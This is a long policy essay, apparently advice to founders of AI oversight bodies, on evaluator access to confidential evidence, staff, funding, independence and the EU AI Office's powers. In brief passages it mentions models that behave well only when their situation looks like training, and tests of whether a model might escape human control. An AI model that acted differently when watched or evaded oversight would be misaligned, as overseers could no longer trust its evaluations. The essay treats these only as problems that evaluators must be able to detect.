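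The difference between 1.97 and two is almost certainly smaller than the measurement error. But a reader who sees "not yet by a factor of 2" would assume a margin that Anthropic's own staff were not sure existed. An institution that sets numerical thresholds should ask for the estimate and its range, rather than accept a statement that a company is below the threshold.

As METR's access grew, the public could check less of its evidence. Anthropic's reason for the November cuts was that the material could help other AI developers move faster. That concern is hard to dismiss when many people worry about the pace of development. But METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

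*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), written before these reviews, argues that nobody can develop safety standards while everyone has to rely on an evaluator's opaque judgement. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make claims precise enough for an auditor to confirm or refute. On this view, it is too early to talk of "auditing". Cotra's objection applies to a public institution as much as to METR, because government backing does not improve the method.

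Evaluators still have good reason to accept confidential evidence, because without it the October review would have missed the examples that changed the reviewers' opinion. A public institution can reduce the problem by deciding for itself what to withhold and letting the company appeal. It could also show the full evidence to a team that did not write the assessment, and publish more once the information has lost its commercial value.

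### Contact with company staff

Evaluators can rarely understand records without talking to the people who made them. In October 2026, OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, led to a public dispute over how freely company staff may talk to evaluators.

ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both the researchers' account and OpenAI's. OpenAI called the matter a breach of trust and said an investigation had found that the three researchers violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust. It gave no further details.

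The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company had told him it dismissed him because of how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody had explained what he had done wrong. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI models can still be monitored. According to the three researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. The researchers feared that OpenAI's internal and public statements about the dismissals had made staff less willing to disagree openly about safety.

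Outsiders cannot settle this without knowing what information was shared. Both accounts could be true, because an employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing work the company assigned. It is more useful for a founder to know that Korbak, by his own account, was responsible for talking to an evaluator and still did not know where the limits were. Colleagues who saw him lose his job may well decide to tell evaluators less.

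Existing whistleblower laws only partly cover such cases. California's SB 53 protects employees who work on serious AI risks if they report a danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It does not cover reports to a private evaluator such as METR. The law also concerns warnings about dangers and violations, while evaluators mostly need ordinary explanations, such as why a monitor was switched off on a particular day.

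A public institution's mandate could let any company employee answer its questions without the employer's permission. It could also require a company that dismisses an employee within, say, two years of answering to prove that it had another reason. Companies will object that this makes it harder to protect secrets, including security details that would help someone steal a model. The objection is reasonable if the institution is careless. A founder can address it with penalties for leaks by the institution's staff, a secure channel for documents, and a rule that company employees may describe security measures only on the institution's premises. If the evaluator is private, its contract with the company should list what staff may discuss and name someone to decide doubtful cases quickly.

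### Employees, secondees and panels

Anthropic says it wants outside evaluators who understand how a test can go wrong, for example because a model behaves well only when its situation looks like training. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, similarly says in EconoTimes' report that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. A founder has to decide whether to employ such people, borrow them or consult them.

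Hiring employees is the most expensive option and the only one that lets an institution retain what it learns. Employees know why last year's test failed, can start on the day a company sends a model, and can run the same test on every company. Their knowledge goes out of date quickly, though, and Stix wants them to have time to keep learning. She also warns against hiring only engineers. Lawyers have to draft rules that fit the test results, and social scientists can tell whether a rule meets a need people actually have.

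In a secondment, an organisation lends an employee for a fixed period and usually takes them back. An engineer seconded from an AI company brings knowledge that nobody outside the industry has, but is unlikely to embarrass the company they expect to return to. Secondments between public institutions carry less risk. A national institute could lend testers to an international one for a year and get them back with wider experience. METR's team at Anthropic resembles a secondment in the opposite direction, since the evaluators work inside the company but belong to METR. A long stay could make them sympathetic to the company, so an institution that copies the arrangement should rotate its evaluators.

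Expert panels cost little and can include people who would never take a government job. Stix cites the OECD's network of AI experts and the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group as examples. A panel that meets four times a year cannot run a five-week test, but it can help when the evidence is ambiguous. METR found that much of the evidence it saw for its November assessment had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine them. A panel with access to the same evidence could have given a third opinion.

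For a testing institution, I would have employees do the work, use secondees for skills it needs only briefly, and keep a panel to challenge its methods. A coordinator that never works directly with models could reasonably rely on secondees and panels for most of its technical advice.

### Pay, clearances, conflicts and nationality

Pay is the obvious obstacle. AISI advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000 in 2025, which is a lot for the British civil service but a fraction of what a senior researcher can earn at a frontier company, including shares. The ordinary US federal scale stops just below $200,000. Some people accept less because the work interests them or because they worry about AI, as Geoffrey Irving did when he left Google DeepMind to join AISI. An institution can recruit a few leaders this way, but it shouldn't count on 40 mid-career engineers with mortgages doing the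 same. Founders can ask legislators for an exemption from the normal pay scale, limited to named technical jobs so that it doesn't cause resentment elsewhere.

**Security clearances** shrink the pool of candidates. A US clearance normally requires American citizenship, and many AI researchers in the United States were born abroad. A Top Secret investigation often takes more than six months, and a recruit with another offer may not wait. It makes sense to keep a small cleared team for nuclear, biological and the most sensitive hacking tests, and to let new staff start on other work. If the institution classifies everything, it can't publish its methods, and outside researchers can't find its mistakes.

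**Conflicts of interest** are hard to avoid because the people who know most about frontier models have usually worked for the companies that build them. In April 2026, Collin Burns lasted four days as the new head of CAISI. According to Asia Society, the White House pushed him out because he had worked at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with parts of the administration. The Commerce Department replaced him with Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science.

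A rule against hiring former company staff would have excluded Burns openly and in advance, but it would also exclude many of the qualified candidates. Anthropic's own criteria for evaluators are narrower. Evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially. A public institution could adopt those rules and also bar new staff from working on their former employer's models for two years. It also has to consider where staff go next, because a tester who hopes for a job at a company has a reason to be lenient with it. Requiring staff to disclose job talks would be a small burden. A long ban on joining the industry would be more effective but would deter applicants who already face a pay cut.

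Nationality matters most in an international body. Stix expects founding states to want their citizens on the staff, and notes that this can lead to hiring for political reasons, regardless of the expertise the institution needs. The UN Charter sensibly makes efficiency, competence and integrity the paramount consideration in hiring, with due regard to geography. A quota of one post per country cannot work in a small testing team, since a membership of 38, as in the World AI Cooperation Organization, would outnumber a staff of 23. Members could share administrative posts and training places more evenly and fill the testing jobs by open competition.

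States may also object to particular staff. In 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several of the International Atomic Energy Agency's most experienced inspectors. An AI institution whose members or companies can reject testers by nationality could lose its best team just before an important test. Its founders should require a stated reason for each rejection and let a neutral party decide whether it is good enough.

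### An illustration: 40 releases a year

*All the figures in this example are invented, except the access periods for comparison.*

Suppose companies release 40 models a year that fall within an institution's mandate, and the institution tests half of them. If each test takes six specialists five weeks, or 30 person-weeks, the 20 tests take 600 person-weeks a year.

If a tester spends seven weeks of the year on leave and public holidays, two off sick, four in training, and 13 writing new tasks and repairing old ones, 26 weeks remain for testing. The 600 weeks of testing would then require about 23 testers, and testing all 40 releases would require about 46. Both figures exclude the managers, lawyers, security staff and engineers who keep the systems running.

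The total also doesn't show which skill is scarcest. If every team of six needs a biologist, 20 tests take 100 biologist-weeks, which requires four biologists. If one resigns, the other three have 78 weeks between them, enough for only 15 full tests. Losing one of its 23 testers therefore cuts the institution's output by a quarter, and finding and clearing a replacement may take many months.

Suppose each company gives the institution ten business days of access, as METR had with Mythos 5.1, instead of five weeks, and nothing else changes. Completing 30 person-weeks of work in two weeks takes 15 people, if the work can be divided. The annual total is still 600 person-weeks, so by that measure 23 testers are still enough.

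The testing team would first lose the ability to test two models at once. Two overlapping tests now need 30 people, whereas with five weeks' access the same staff could have run three at once with 18. Overlaps would be common, because 20 two-week tests would fill 40 weeks of the year even if companies spaced their launches perfectly. When tests overlapped, the head of testing would have to skip a model or shorten the work. The cuts would probably fall on open-ended experiments and the slow reading of transcripts, which are also the most likely to reveal something nobody had thought to look for.

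The institution could hire more testers, but it would need 45 people to run three tests at once in two-week windows, nearly as many as it would need to test every release with five weeks' access. Longer access would require far fewer staff. With the full 30 days that the June order allows for, each test would need seven people, so 23 testers could again run three tests at once if no more than two were on leave.

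## Paying for the institution and protecting its independence

Whoever controls an institution's budget determines whether it can hire 45 testers or only 23, and can also use the money to influence what the testers look at and what they publish. Founders have four main sources of funding: yearly appropriations from a legislature, fees on the companies the institution regulates, contributions from member states, and an endowment. Each gives somebody leverage over the institution, so founders have to decide whose leverage would do the least harm.

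The budgets of existing bodies suggest roughly what an institution to govern AI might cost. The table gives rounded figures, mostly for 2025, for the IAEA, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the IPCC and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The IPCC's budget is an estimate from Wallsten's *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (2026).

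| Body | Yearly budget | Staff | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Over €400 million | About 2,500 | Member states |
| OPCW | About €85 million | About 500 | Member states |
| IPCC | $6–8 million | Fewer than 20 in the secretariat | Voluntary contributions from governments |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | About $940 million | About 2,800 | Fees on licence holders |

The IPCC looks cheap because it doesn't pay the hundreds of scientists who write its reports. Their universities and governments pay their salaries. An AI body could copy this arrangement, but AI companies employ many of the people best qualified to help, so those companies would be donating much of the body's labour.

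### Yearly appropriations

A legislature that votes on an agency's budget every year can weaken the agency without repealing its mandate. This gives leverage to the finance ministry and the legislators on the budget committee. That leverage has a good democratic justification, since an agency that wastes money or exceeds its powers has to answer to elected politicians within months. But the same politicians can pass an ambitious law and then decline to fund it. Wallsten considers the US AI Safety Institute, which had $10 million, chronically underfunded.

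Funding can also stop. The US government shutdown of October and November 2025 lasted 43 days. If a law gave evaluators 30 days with each model before release, a shutdown that long could outlast the whole period. Founders can guard against this by asking for budgets that cover several years and by pausing any deadline while the evaluators cannot work.

### Fees on regulated companies

By law, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has to recover most of its budget from the companies it licenses. This spares taxpayers most of the cost and lets the agency grow with the industry. But Congress still sets the total each year, so the fees don't remove legislative control.

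The companies gain leverage too, especially the largest ones. The clearest failure was in banking, where the Office of Thrift Supervision oversaw American savings banks and depended on their fees. Washington Mutual alone supplied 12–15% of its revenue. Banks could also choose their regulator to some extent. In 2007 Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, changed its legal status so that the office would supervise it. A Senate investigation later found that the office had recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies at Washington Mutual over five years without forcing the bank to correct them. Washington Mutual collapsed in 2008, and two years later Congress passed a law abolishing the office.

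Fees were probably only one cause of this leniency, but the case is a reason for caution about letting AI companies choose among several fee-funded verifiers or state offices. A company should owe the fee whatever the regulator finds, and should not be able to switch to another regulator.

Fees can also give an industry a say over how its regulator works. The US Food and Drug Administration has charged drug companies to review their applications since 1992. Its authority to do so expires every five years, and before each renewal it negotiates with the industry over goals such as how quickly it will finish reviews. Faster reviews can benefit patients too, but an AI agency in the same position might find it hard to ask for more testing time while it needed companies' support for its budget.

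#### A worked example: a $50 million levy

*The agency and its budget are invented. The $17 billion revenue figure is real.*

Suppose a single company pays the full cost of a $50 million-a-year AI agency. If the company earns $17 billion a quarter, as Anthropic did in the third quarter of 2026 according to a securities filing that Fortune reported on in November, the agency would cost about 0.07% of the $68 billion the company earns in a year. If the agency spent as much per employee as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, about $335,000, it could employ about 150 people. AI testers and computing power would probably cost more, so it would employ fewer.

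The levy is tiny for a company of this size, but a badly designed one could hurt smaller companies. If five companies each paid $10 million, the one with $68 billion in revenue would pay 0.015% of it, while one with $500 million, the level at which the heaviest duties begin in California and New York, would pay 2%. Basing each company's share on revenue would avoid this problem. Basing it on profit would not work well, because a company that was losing money would pay nothing, however dangerous its models were.

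Legislators also have to choose between fixing the rate companies pay and fixing the total they pay together. With a fixed rate, the agency's budget would double whenever the industry's revenue doubled, whether or not the agency had more work, and would shrink in a downturn, when companies might be cutting their own safety staff. Fixing the total for several years and recalculating each company's share annually would be better. A large payer could still leave the market or merge with another, so the agency should hold a reserve.

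### Contributions from member states

International organisations usually charge each member dues based roughly on the size of its economy, and many also accept voluntary contributions. The biggest payers have the most leverage because the organisation cannot easily make them pay. *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution* (Harris and Deb, 2024) reports that the United States withheld more than $1 billion in UN dues in the 1990s in protest at what it considered inefficiency. In 2011 the United States stopped paying UNESCO after the members admitted Palestine, a decision unrelated to UNESCO's programmes, and UNESCO lost 22% of its regular budget.

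The UN limits any one member's share of its regular budget to 22%. An AI body could set a lower limit so it would survive losing its largest contributor, but the other members would have to pay more. The World AI Cooperation Organization's contribution classes offer no such protection if one member pays far more than the rest.

Voluntary donors have another kind of influence, since they often decide what the organisation may spend their money on. Harris and Deb report that the United States gave the World Health Organization $893 million in 2018–19, about 15% of its budget, and that the Gates Foundation gave $531 million. The foundation has no vote, but it provided about 9% of the budget, more than almost any government. A founder can accept such gifts and still limit donors' influence by requiring them to support the whole programme.

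### Endowments

An endowment is money that an institution invests so that it can live on the returns. In principle, donors lose their leverage once they have handed over the money. Wallsten, who heads the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank, wants to fund a research institute on AI governance this way. He compares it to the RAND Corporation, where researchers developed much of the theory of nuclear deterrence after the Second World War. The institute would analyse competition between AI developers, ways to verify agreements, and whether existing rules change what companies do. He argues that it would not need access to proprietary models, so companies could not punish it by withdrawing access.

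The institute would have 14 resident scholars (ten senior researchers and four postdocs), 12 other permanent staff, and 20–30 visitors a year. Wallsten puts the cost at about $12 million a year. Spending 5% of a $250 million endowment annually would cover that, providing $12.5 million. AI companies could supply the endowment, but the gift would be irrevocable and donors would have no board seats or veto. Trustees would serve staggered terms, and the conflict-of-interest rules would be public.

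Each of these rules responds to an earlier failure. Oxford closed its Future of Humanity Institute in 2024 even though the institute could raise money, so Wallsten's institute would not belong to a university. In his view, the Partnership on AI, which technology companies founded and largely fund, tends towards consensus and avoids work that would make its funders uncomfortable. He would also keep the institute out of Washington and Brussels, where scholars would face pressure to network.

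The plan is weakest in its first years. Wallsten would start with a smaller commitment, probably from two or three AI companies and one or two foundations, and raise the endowment during the first two years of work. The institute would then be studying companies while asking them for $250 million. He acknowledges that founders have more influence over an institution than anyone who comes later, but his donor rules apply only to money already received. It would be safer to secure the endowment before publishing anything about the donors, or to raise the first two years' costs entirely from foundations.

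The endowment might also never be raised. Wallsten's detailed budget assumes no endowment income, and he points out that the founders of the Santa Fe Institute, his main model, hoped for $300 million. Forty years later, the institute operates on $9–11 million a year and often runs a deficit. An irrevocable gift can also run out. Meta put $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about what users may post, and added $150 million in 2022. Meta could have refused to pay the second sum, even though it could not take back the first.

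Endowments suit small research bodies better than regulators. An agency costing $50 million a year would need a $1 billion endowment at the same 5% rate, and elected politicians would have little control over how it used its powers. For an investigator or enforcer, a compulsory levy with a total fixed for several years seems a better compromise.

### Appointment, removal and fixed terms

A protected income gives an institution little protection if the government can appoint a head who declines to use it. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve, so that Congress cannot underfund it through yearly appropriations. In February 2025 its new acting director, appointed by President Trump, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau did not need its next payment. That July, Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw by almost half.

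Fixed terms are meant to prevent a government from replacing officials whose decisions it dislikes. The five members of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission serve staggered five-year terms, no more than three may belong to one party, and the statute lets the president remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. President Trump nevertheless dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025, years before his term ended, and Hanson said he was given no cause. American courts have also narrowed such protections in recent years, so a founder of an AI institution in the United States cannot rely on the wording of a statute alone.

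International officials are no safer from dismissal. In 2000 the OPCW's members unanimously reappointed José Bustani as director-general, a year before his first term ended. In 2002 the United States, which paid 22% of the budget, campaigned to remove him. Members voted 48 to 7 to dismiss him, with 43 abstentions. The following year an international labour tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him compensation, but the organisation already had a new head.

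The tribunal's ruling came too late to protect the OPCW's independence, so an AI institution's founders should require a hearing before its head can be dismissed. They could require written reasons and a finding by a neutral panel, and keep the head in office until the panel reports, unless there is evidence of a crime. The drawback is that an incompetent head would stay longer. A single, non-renewable term of six or seven years would also help, because a head who cannot be reappointed has less reason to please the people who decide appointments. Members of the first board need terms of different lengths, or the founding government will choose every member at once.

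### Publication and the revolving door

An institution that needs a minister's permission to publish can be silenced even while it keeps its staff and budget, as CAISI reportedly was for a time in June 2026. Founders can make publication the default by requiring the institution to release each finding within a set period, say 60 days, unless it records a specific security reason for delay. The IPCC has a partial safeguard. Governments approve each report's summary for policymakers line by line but cannot rewrite the underlying scientific chapters, so readers can compare the two.

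Capture can also happen without any instruction from above, if staff absorb the companies' assumptions or hope to work for them. American banking law guards against this by barring federal examiners who have had a leading role in supervising a bank from taking a paid job there for a year after leaving the regulator. It does not impose a general ban on joining the industry.

The rule would need some adjustment for AI because there are only about five frontier companies, and someone who led tests for all of them couldn't work for any of them for a year. The institution could assign each lead tester to two companies at a time, or pay part of a tester's salary during the waiting period. The rule should also cover consultancy and shares, since a company can reward a former official without hiring them.

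### How two safety institutes changed direction

In 2025 the British and American governments both renamed their AI safety institutes and redefined their work. They could do so without new legislation because neither institute had been established by statute.

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to a parliamentary committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected its focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute gained a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office. The government also said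 the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* describes as a significant departure from its original mandate.

Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", as TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* reports. He was mostly right about testing frontier models, which the institute was still doing in 2026. But the change removed a potential advocate inside government for addressing bias and other social harms. The announcement of the new name also included an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy grow, so the department that runs the institute was making a deal with a company whose models the institute tests.

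In the United States, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. His reasons were more hostile to the old institute. According to CIO Dive, he complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The centre would concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and would look for malign foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2025). It stayed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology and became the industry's main government contact for testing, as NIST (2025) told its advisory committee.

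Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Wallsten writes that the government dismantled the institute and completely transformed its mission, from safety to deregulation. The advocacy group ARI, cited in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the continuation of the core mission under a new name. Later events support ARI's view more than Wallsten's. By mid-2026 the centre had testing agreements with five large AI companies, and bills in Congress would give it far more power than the old institute had.

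Even so, both governments changed an institution's aims by announcement. An elected government is entitled to change its AI policy, but a statute can make such a change slower and easier to contest. It could name the risks the institution must study, and require a minister who wants to drop one to tell the legislature why and who will take over the work.

### Does formal independence improve performance?

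Governments could ignore all these protections even if a treaty required them. In *Beyond Institutional Design* (2017), Lall tested whether formal independence predicts how well international organisations perform. He collected ratings of 53 organisations from assessments by the British, Australian, Danish, Dutch and Swedish governments. The assessments covered whether the organisations met their objectives, used money well and responded to the people they were supposed to serve.

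Lall then used the same six questions to measure each organisation's formal and actual autonomy from states. Three were about whether the staff propose policies, draft the budget and prepare the governing body's agenda. One was about voting, since a unanimity rule gives every state a veto. The last two were about non-state funding, through donations or the organisation's own earnings. He took the answers for formal autonomy from treaties and rules of procedure, and those for actual autonomy from a survey of the organisations' heads and from their accounts.

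The two measures often differed, and their correlation of 0.35 was not statistically significant. Actual autonomy predicted better performance at the 1% significance level in five of six statistical models, while formal autonomy did not predict it significantly in any. In the model that averaged all the governments' ratings, one extra point of actual autonomy was associated with a rise of 0.11 on a performance scale from zero to one.

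Lall's explanation is that states want an effective organisation when they create it, but later find reasons to use it for their own ends. No international authority reliably stops them from breaking the rules they agreed to. He compares two UN food agencies, the World Food Programme (WFP) and the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). Both have almost universal membership, about 4,000 staff and an executive body elected in much the same way, but the WFP had the eighth-highest average rating and the FAO the fifth-lowest.

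This seriously challenges the expectation that good drafting will produce a good institution, but the evidence has limits. The data come from a single period, so some organisations may have gained their autonomy by performing well. More than three-quarters of the organisations worked in fields such as aid, health, education and the environment, and few resemble an AI inspectorate. Unlike these organisations, national agencies often have founding statutes that courts can enforce. Lall also counts income from non-state sources as a sign of autonomy, but an AI regulator could receive that income from AI companies and become more dependent on the industry.

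In his account, organisations had more actual autonomy when their work was technically complex, and so hard for governments to second-guess, and when they worked closely with outside groups that shared their aims and would defend them. An AI testing body should therefore build real expertise early and make itself useful to hospitals, insurers and security teams, who would complain if a government tried to weaken it. AI companies could also be allies, but a regulator that needs them to defend its budget is already partly captured.

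### The race against industry influence

How soon a government acts may matter as much as how it designs the institution. *Regulating AI* (Callander 2025) describes regulating a new industry as a race between what policymakers learn and how powerful the industry becomes. Policymakers don't know at first which rules would be best, and they learn mostly by watching people use the technology. But the industry has to grow for them to learn this way, and growth gives it political power. By the time policymakers know what to do, companies may be strong enough to stop them.

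Callander, a political economist at Stanford, argues that market power does not automatically become political power. An industry's influence depends on how many voters work in or depend on it, how sympathetic the public is, how much money it can spend, and whether its voters live in places that decide elections. He also expects the first companies to lobby against later rivals for technical standards that suit their own approach. New companies would then have a reason to copy the leaders, making the technology harder to change.

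His first remedy is to delegate AI regulation early to an independent agency, preferably a new one dedicated to AI. If legislators prefer an existing agency, they should say clearly which one is in charge, so that companies cannot look for the friendliest agency. Another remedy is to shape the industry so that no company combines great wealth with many jobs and a popular message. Rival companies would then lobby against each other, and policymakers could learn from what each revealed.

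The argument is plausible, but Callander offers no formal model or data, so a founder cannot use it to estimate how long the race lasts. His main example can also be used both for and against him. He suggests that the finance industry might look different if Congress had created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau before the malpractice of the 2000s. He also expects rules such as the Senate filibuster, which usually requires 60 of the 100 senators to agree before a bill can pass, to protect an agency once it exists. But Congress cut the bureau's funding in 2025 through a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority. Starting early may help an agency get established, but it would still have to defend itself afterward.

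The AI industry shows some signs of the division that Callander hopes for. In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political fund of more than $100 million that opposes state regulation of AI. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. A regulator might gain from this split, but Anthropic's lobbying may also be self-interested, since strict rules can keep out competitors.

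### Review and expiry clauses

If founders act before they know enough, as Callander recommends, they will get some things wrong and need a way to correct them. A review clause requires somebody to examine the institution by a set date and report what should change.

An expiry clause, or sunset clause, goes further by forcing a decision, but it also gives leverage to anyone who can block renewal. This happened with the US programme for protecting chemical plants from terrorists. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but a single senator objected to a quick vote in the Senate, and the programme's authority lapsed. Federal inspectors could no longer enforce security rules at about 3,200 high-risk sites. A sunset clause would make it much easier for an AI company to get rid of an inspectorate, because the company would only have to delay a vote.

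For an investigator or enforcer, the safer design is therefore to let the institution continue by default and put the expiry date on the parts most likely to become outdated, such as computing thresholds. If a threshold lapsed, a stricter or simpler rule could apply until the agency adopted a new threshold, so that companies would have no reason to prefer delay.

An expiry date makes more sense for a body that another institution is meant to replace. Harris and Deb proposed that philanthropists spend tens of millions of dollars on an interim international AI institution with 50–60 experts. It would spend three years helping governments draft compatible rules, and its assets could then pass to the UN. The expiry date would reassure governments that private donors were not taking permanent control. But the UN could refuse the assets, so the founders would also need a plan to close the body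 or transfer it to another organization.

Wallsten says the trustees of his institute should revise or abandon its design if, after five years, they cannot point to at least one decision that its work helped to shape, whether about public policy, the design of a regulation or the way a company governs itself. One decision in five years is a low bar for an institute that costs $12 million a year, and almost any institute could find an official willing to say that a report had influenced them. He has a better rule for choosing the reviewers, who should have no stake in the institute's survival or in winning the next review contract.

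Opponents can also use a review to weaken or close an institution. Stix mentions short-lived commissioners for future generations without naming them, but two well-known cases show how such an office can end. Israel's parliament created a commissioner in 2001 who could demand information from public bodies and ask for time to comment on bills. Some members came to resent the interference and the cost, and when the first commissioner's term ended in 2006 they appointed no successor. Hungary's commissioner took office in 2008, but a new constitution merged the country's separate ombudsmen into one office, and from 2012 a deputy with weaker powers did the work.

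Wales has had more success. Its Future Generations Commissioner has a seven-year term under a 2015 act, and public bodies must publish their responses to the commissioner's recommendations. The commissioner cannot hold up a bill, which may be one reason the office has survived. The Israeli office had more power to obstruct legislators, but they could end it by leaving the post empty. A founder can prevent this by having a deputy take over automatically, with full powers, until the legislature appoints a new head.

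## Checking a whole design: the European case

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission must evaluate by August 2028 whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources. By August 2031 the Commission must assess how enforcement has worked and, where appropriate, propose changes, which could include a separate EU agency. Both times it will be reviewing part of its own administration, so it may judge generously. Outsiders can do much the same review earlier, using published documents. They can examine purpose, powers, geography and capacity separately, then look for mismatches between them.

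### Stix's four agencies

The European Parliament asked for a European AI agency in 2017 and again in 2019. The Commission did not include one in the AI Act it proposed in 2021, but Stix still thought an agency was likely within ten years and sketched a version for each of the four roles she describes.

As a coordinator, the agency could help the member states align their AI strategies and pool resources, or connect the bodies that apply the AI Act. Stix thought it would be most useful if it had a clearly defined task that did not overlap with the Commission's work. It could, for example, connect the notified bodies, the organisations that check certain high-risk systems before companies sell them.

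An analyser could choose its own questions. If it found that checks on one kind of high-risk system were slow across the EU, it could recommend authorising more notified bodies to do them. Stix also considered an analyser that answered requests from the Commission and national governments, but thought this kind might find fewer new problems. The agency could instead be an observatory that measured progress in AI, tracked inputs such as computing power, and eventually made forecasts.

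As a policy developer, the agency would be independent of both the Commission and national governments. It would watch for technical developments and propose additions to the Act's list of high-risk systems. As an investigator, it would cover all member states but stay independent of them. It might check that every notified body applied equally high standards.

Stix gave none of these agencies the job of testing frontier models or fining the companies that build them. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added these rules during the negotiations, and they now give the AI Office most of its power over companies. If the EU had founded any of Stix's four agencies straight away, it would have had to widen that agency's mandate within about three years.

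### What the EU built

The EU divided the work of governing AI among several bodies. The European Commission (2024) placed the AI Office in its department for digital policy, DG CONNECT, and made it subject to the department's annual management plan. A separate AI Board has one representative from each member state. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts, whom the Commission appointed in June 2026, advises on general-purpose models. National authorities supervise most AI systems, and the European Data Protection Supervisor covers those that EU institutions use, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

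| Role | Stix's sketch | Who does similar work now |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Connect the bodies that apply the Act | AI Board, with the AI Office as its secretariat |
| Analyser | Track AI and find weak points in how the Act works | AI Office and scientific panel |
| Policy developer | Propose additions to the high-risk list | European Commission |
| Investigator | Check the notified bodies | National authorities, and the Commission in doubtful cases |
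| Enforcer | None | European Commission for general-purpose models, national authorities for most AI systems |

The European design differs most from Stix's plan in policy development. She wanted an outside body to notice new high-risk systems, whereas under the Act the Commission reviews the list of high-risk systems and can amend it unless the Parliament or the member states object. The Commission can therefore act quickly, but nobody has the job of pointing out what it has overlooked. The scientific panel comes closest, because it can send the Office a formal alert about a dangerous model, but its members are part-time advisers on general-purpose models.

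### Purpose: enforcement beside promotion

The AI Office combines all five roles, although the Commission makes the final decision on fines. It also promotes AI. The European Commission's recruitment notice, *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), describes it as the team responsible for both implementing the Act and fostering trustworthy AI development. *The European AI Office*, an official EU page on data.europa.eu, describes the mission as supporting the people who are building Europe's AI future.

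Only two of the Office's six units, Regulation and Compliance and AI Safety, exist mainly to apply the Act. According to EUbusiness, one of the others funds research and coordinates GenAI4EU, a programme that encourages companies to develop models and build them into products. Another encourages the use of AI and oversees the creation of AI Factories, which give companies access to supercomputers. By August 2026 the two enforcement units had 71 staff, about half of the Office.

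The history of the US Atomic Energy Commission is a reason to ask whether the same people must decide when the two purposes conflict. Suppose the AI Safety unit wanted to restrict a model that a European company had developed with a grant from another unit. Different staff would handle the grant and the case, but they would share a director and a political head, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty. The Atomic Energy Commission's two sides also shared their commissioners.

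There is no sign yet that the Office's promotional work has softened any of its cases. But its first big cases concern OpenAI and Anthropic, American companies that its promotional units have little reason to protect, so a case against a European company would be a better test.

### The powers in force since August

The Office's powers over general-purpose models form a sequence, as Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explains.

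1. The Office can require a company to supply documents, such as technical files and summaries of its training data.
2. If these are not enough, or the scientific panel raises an alert, the Office can evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so. It can demand access to the model and its source code.
3. If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require the company to comply or reduce the risk. It can also have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the EU market.
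4. The Commission can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Office may open a structured dialogue with the company before evaluating a model or requiring measures. If the company offers commitments that deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases. This could produce results years before a fine would, provided the commitments are precise enough to check.

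Christoph gives a lower maximum fine, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for withholding information or access. That appears to be a mistake. Article 101 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, applies the 3% maximum to those offences too. The difference matters because a company with something to hide might choose to pay the smaller fine.

None of these powers lets officials enter a company's offices to inspect its machines or copy its logs, which leaves a gap in the sequence between documents and evaluation. A model can behave well in an evaluation even if the company runs its own tests carelessly. The maximum fine also depends on turnover in the previous financial year, so if a company's sales grow tenfold in a year, the Commission can fine it only 0.3% of its current turnover.

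### Does the Act cover a test?

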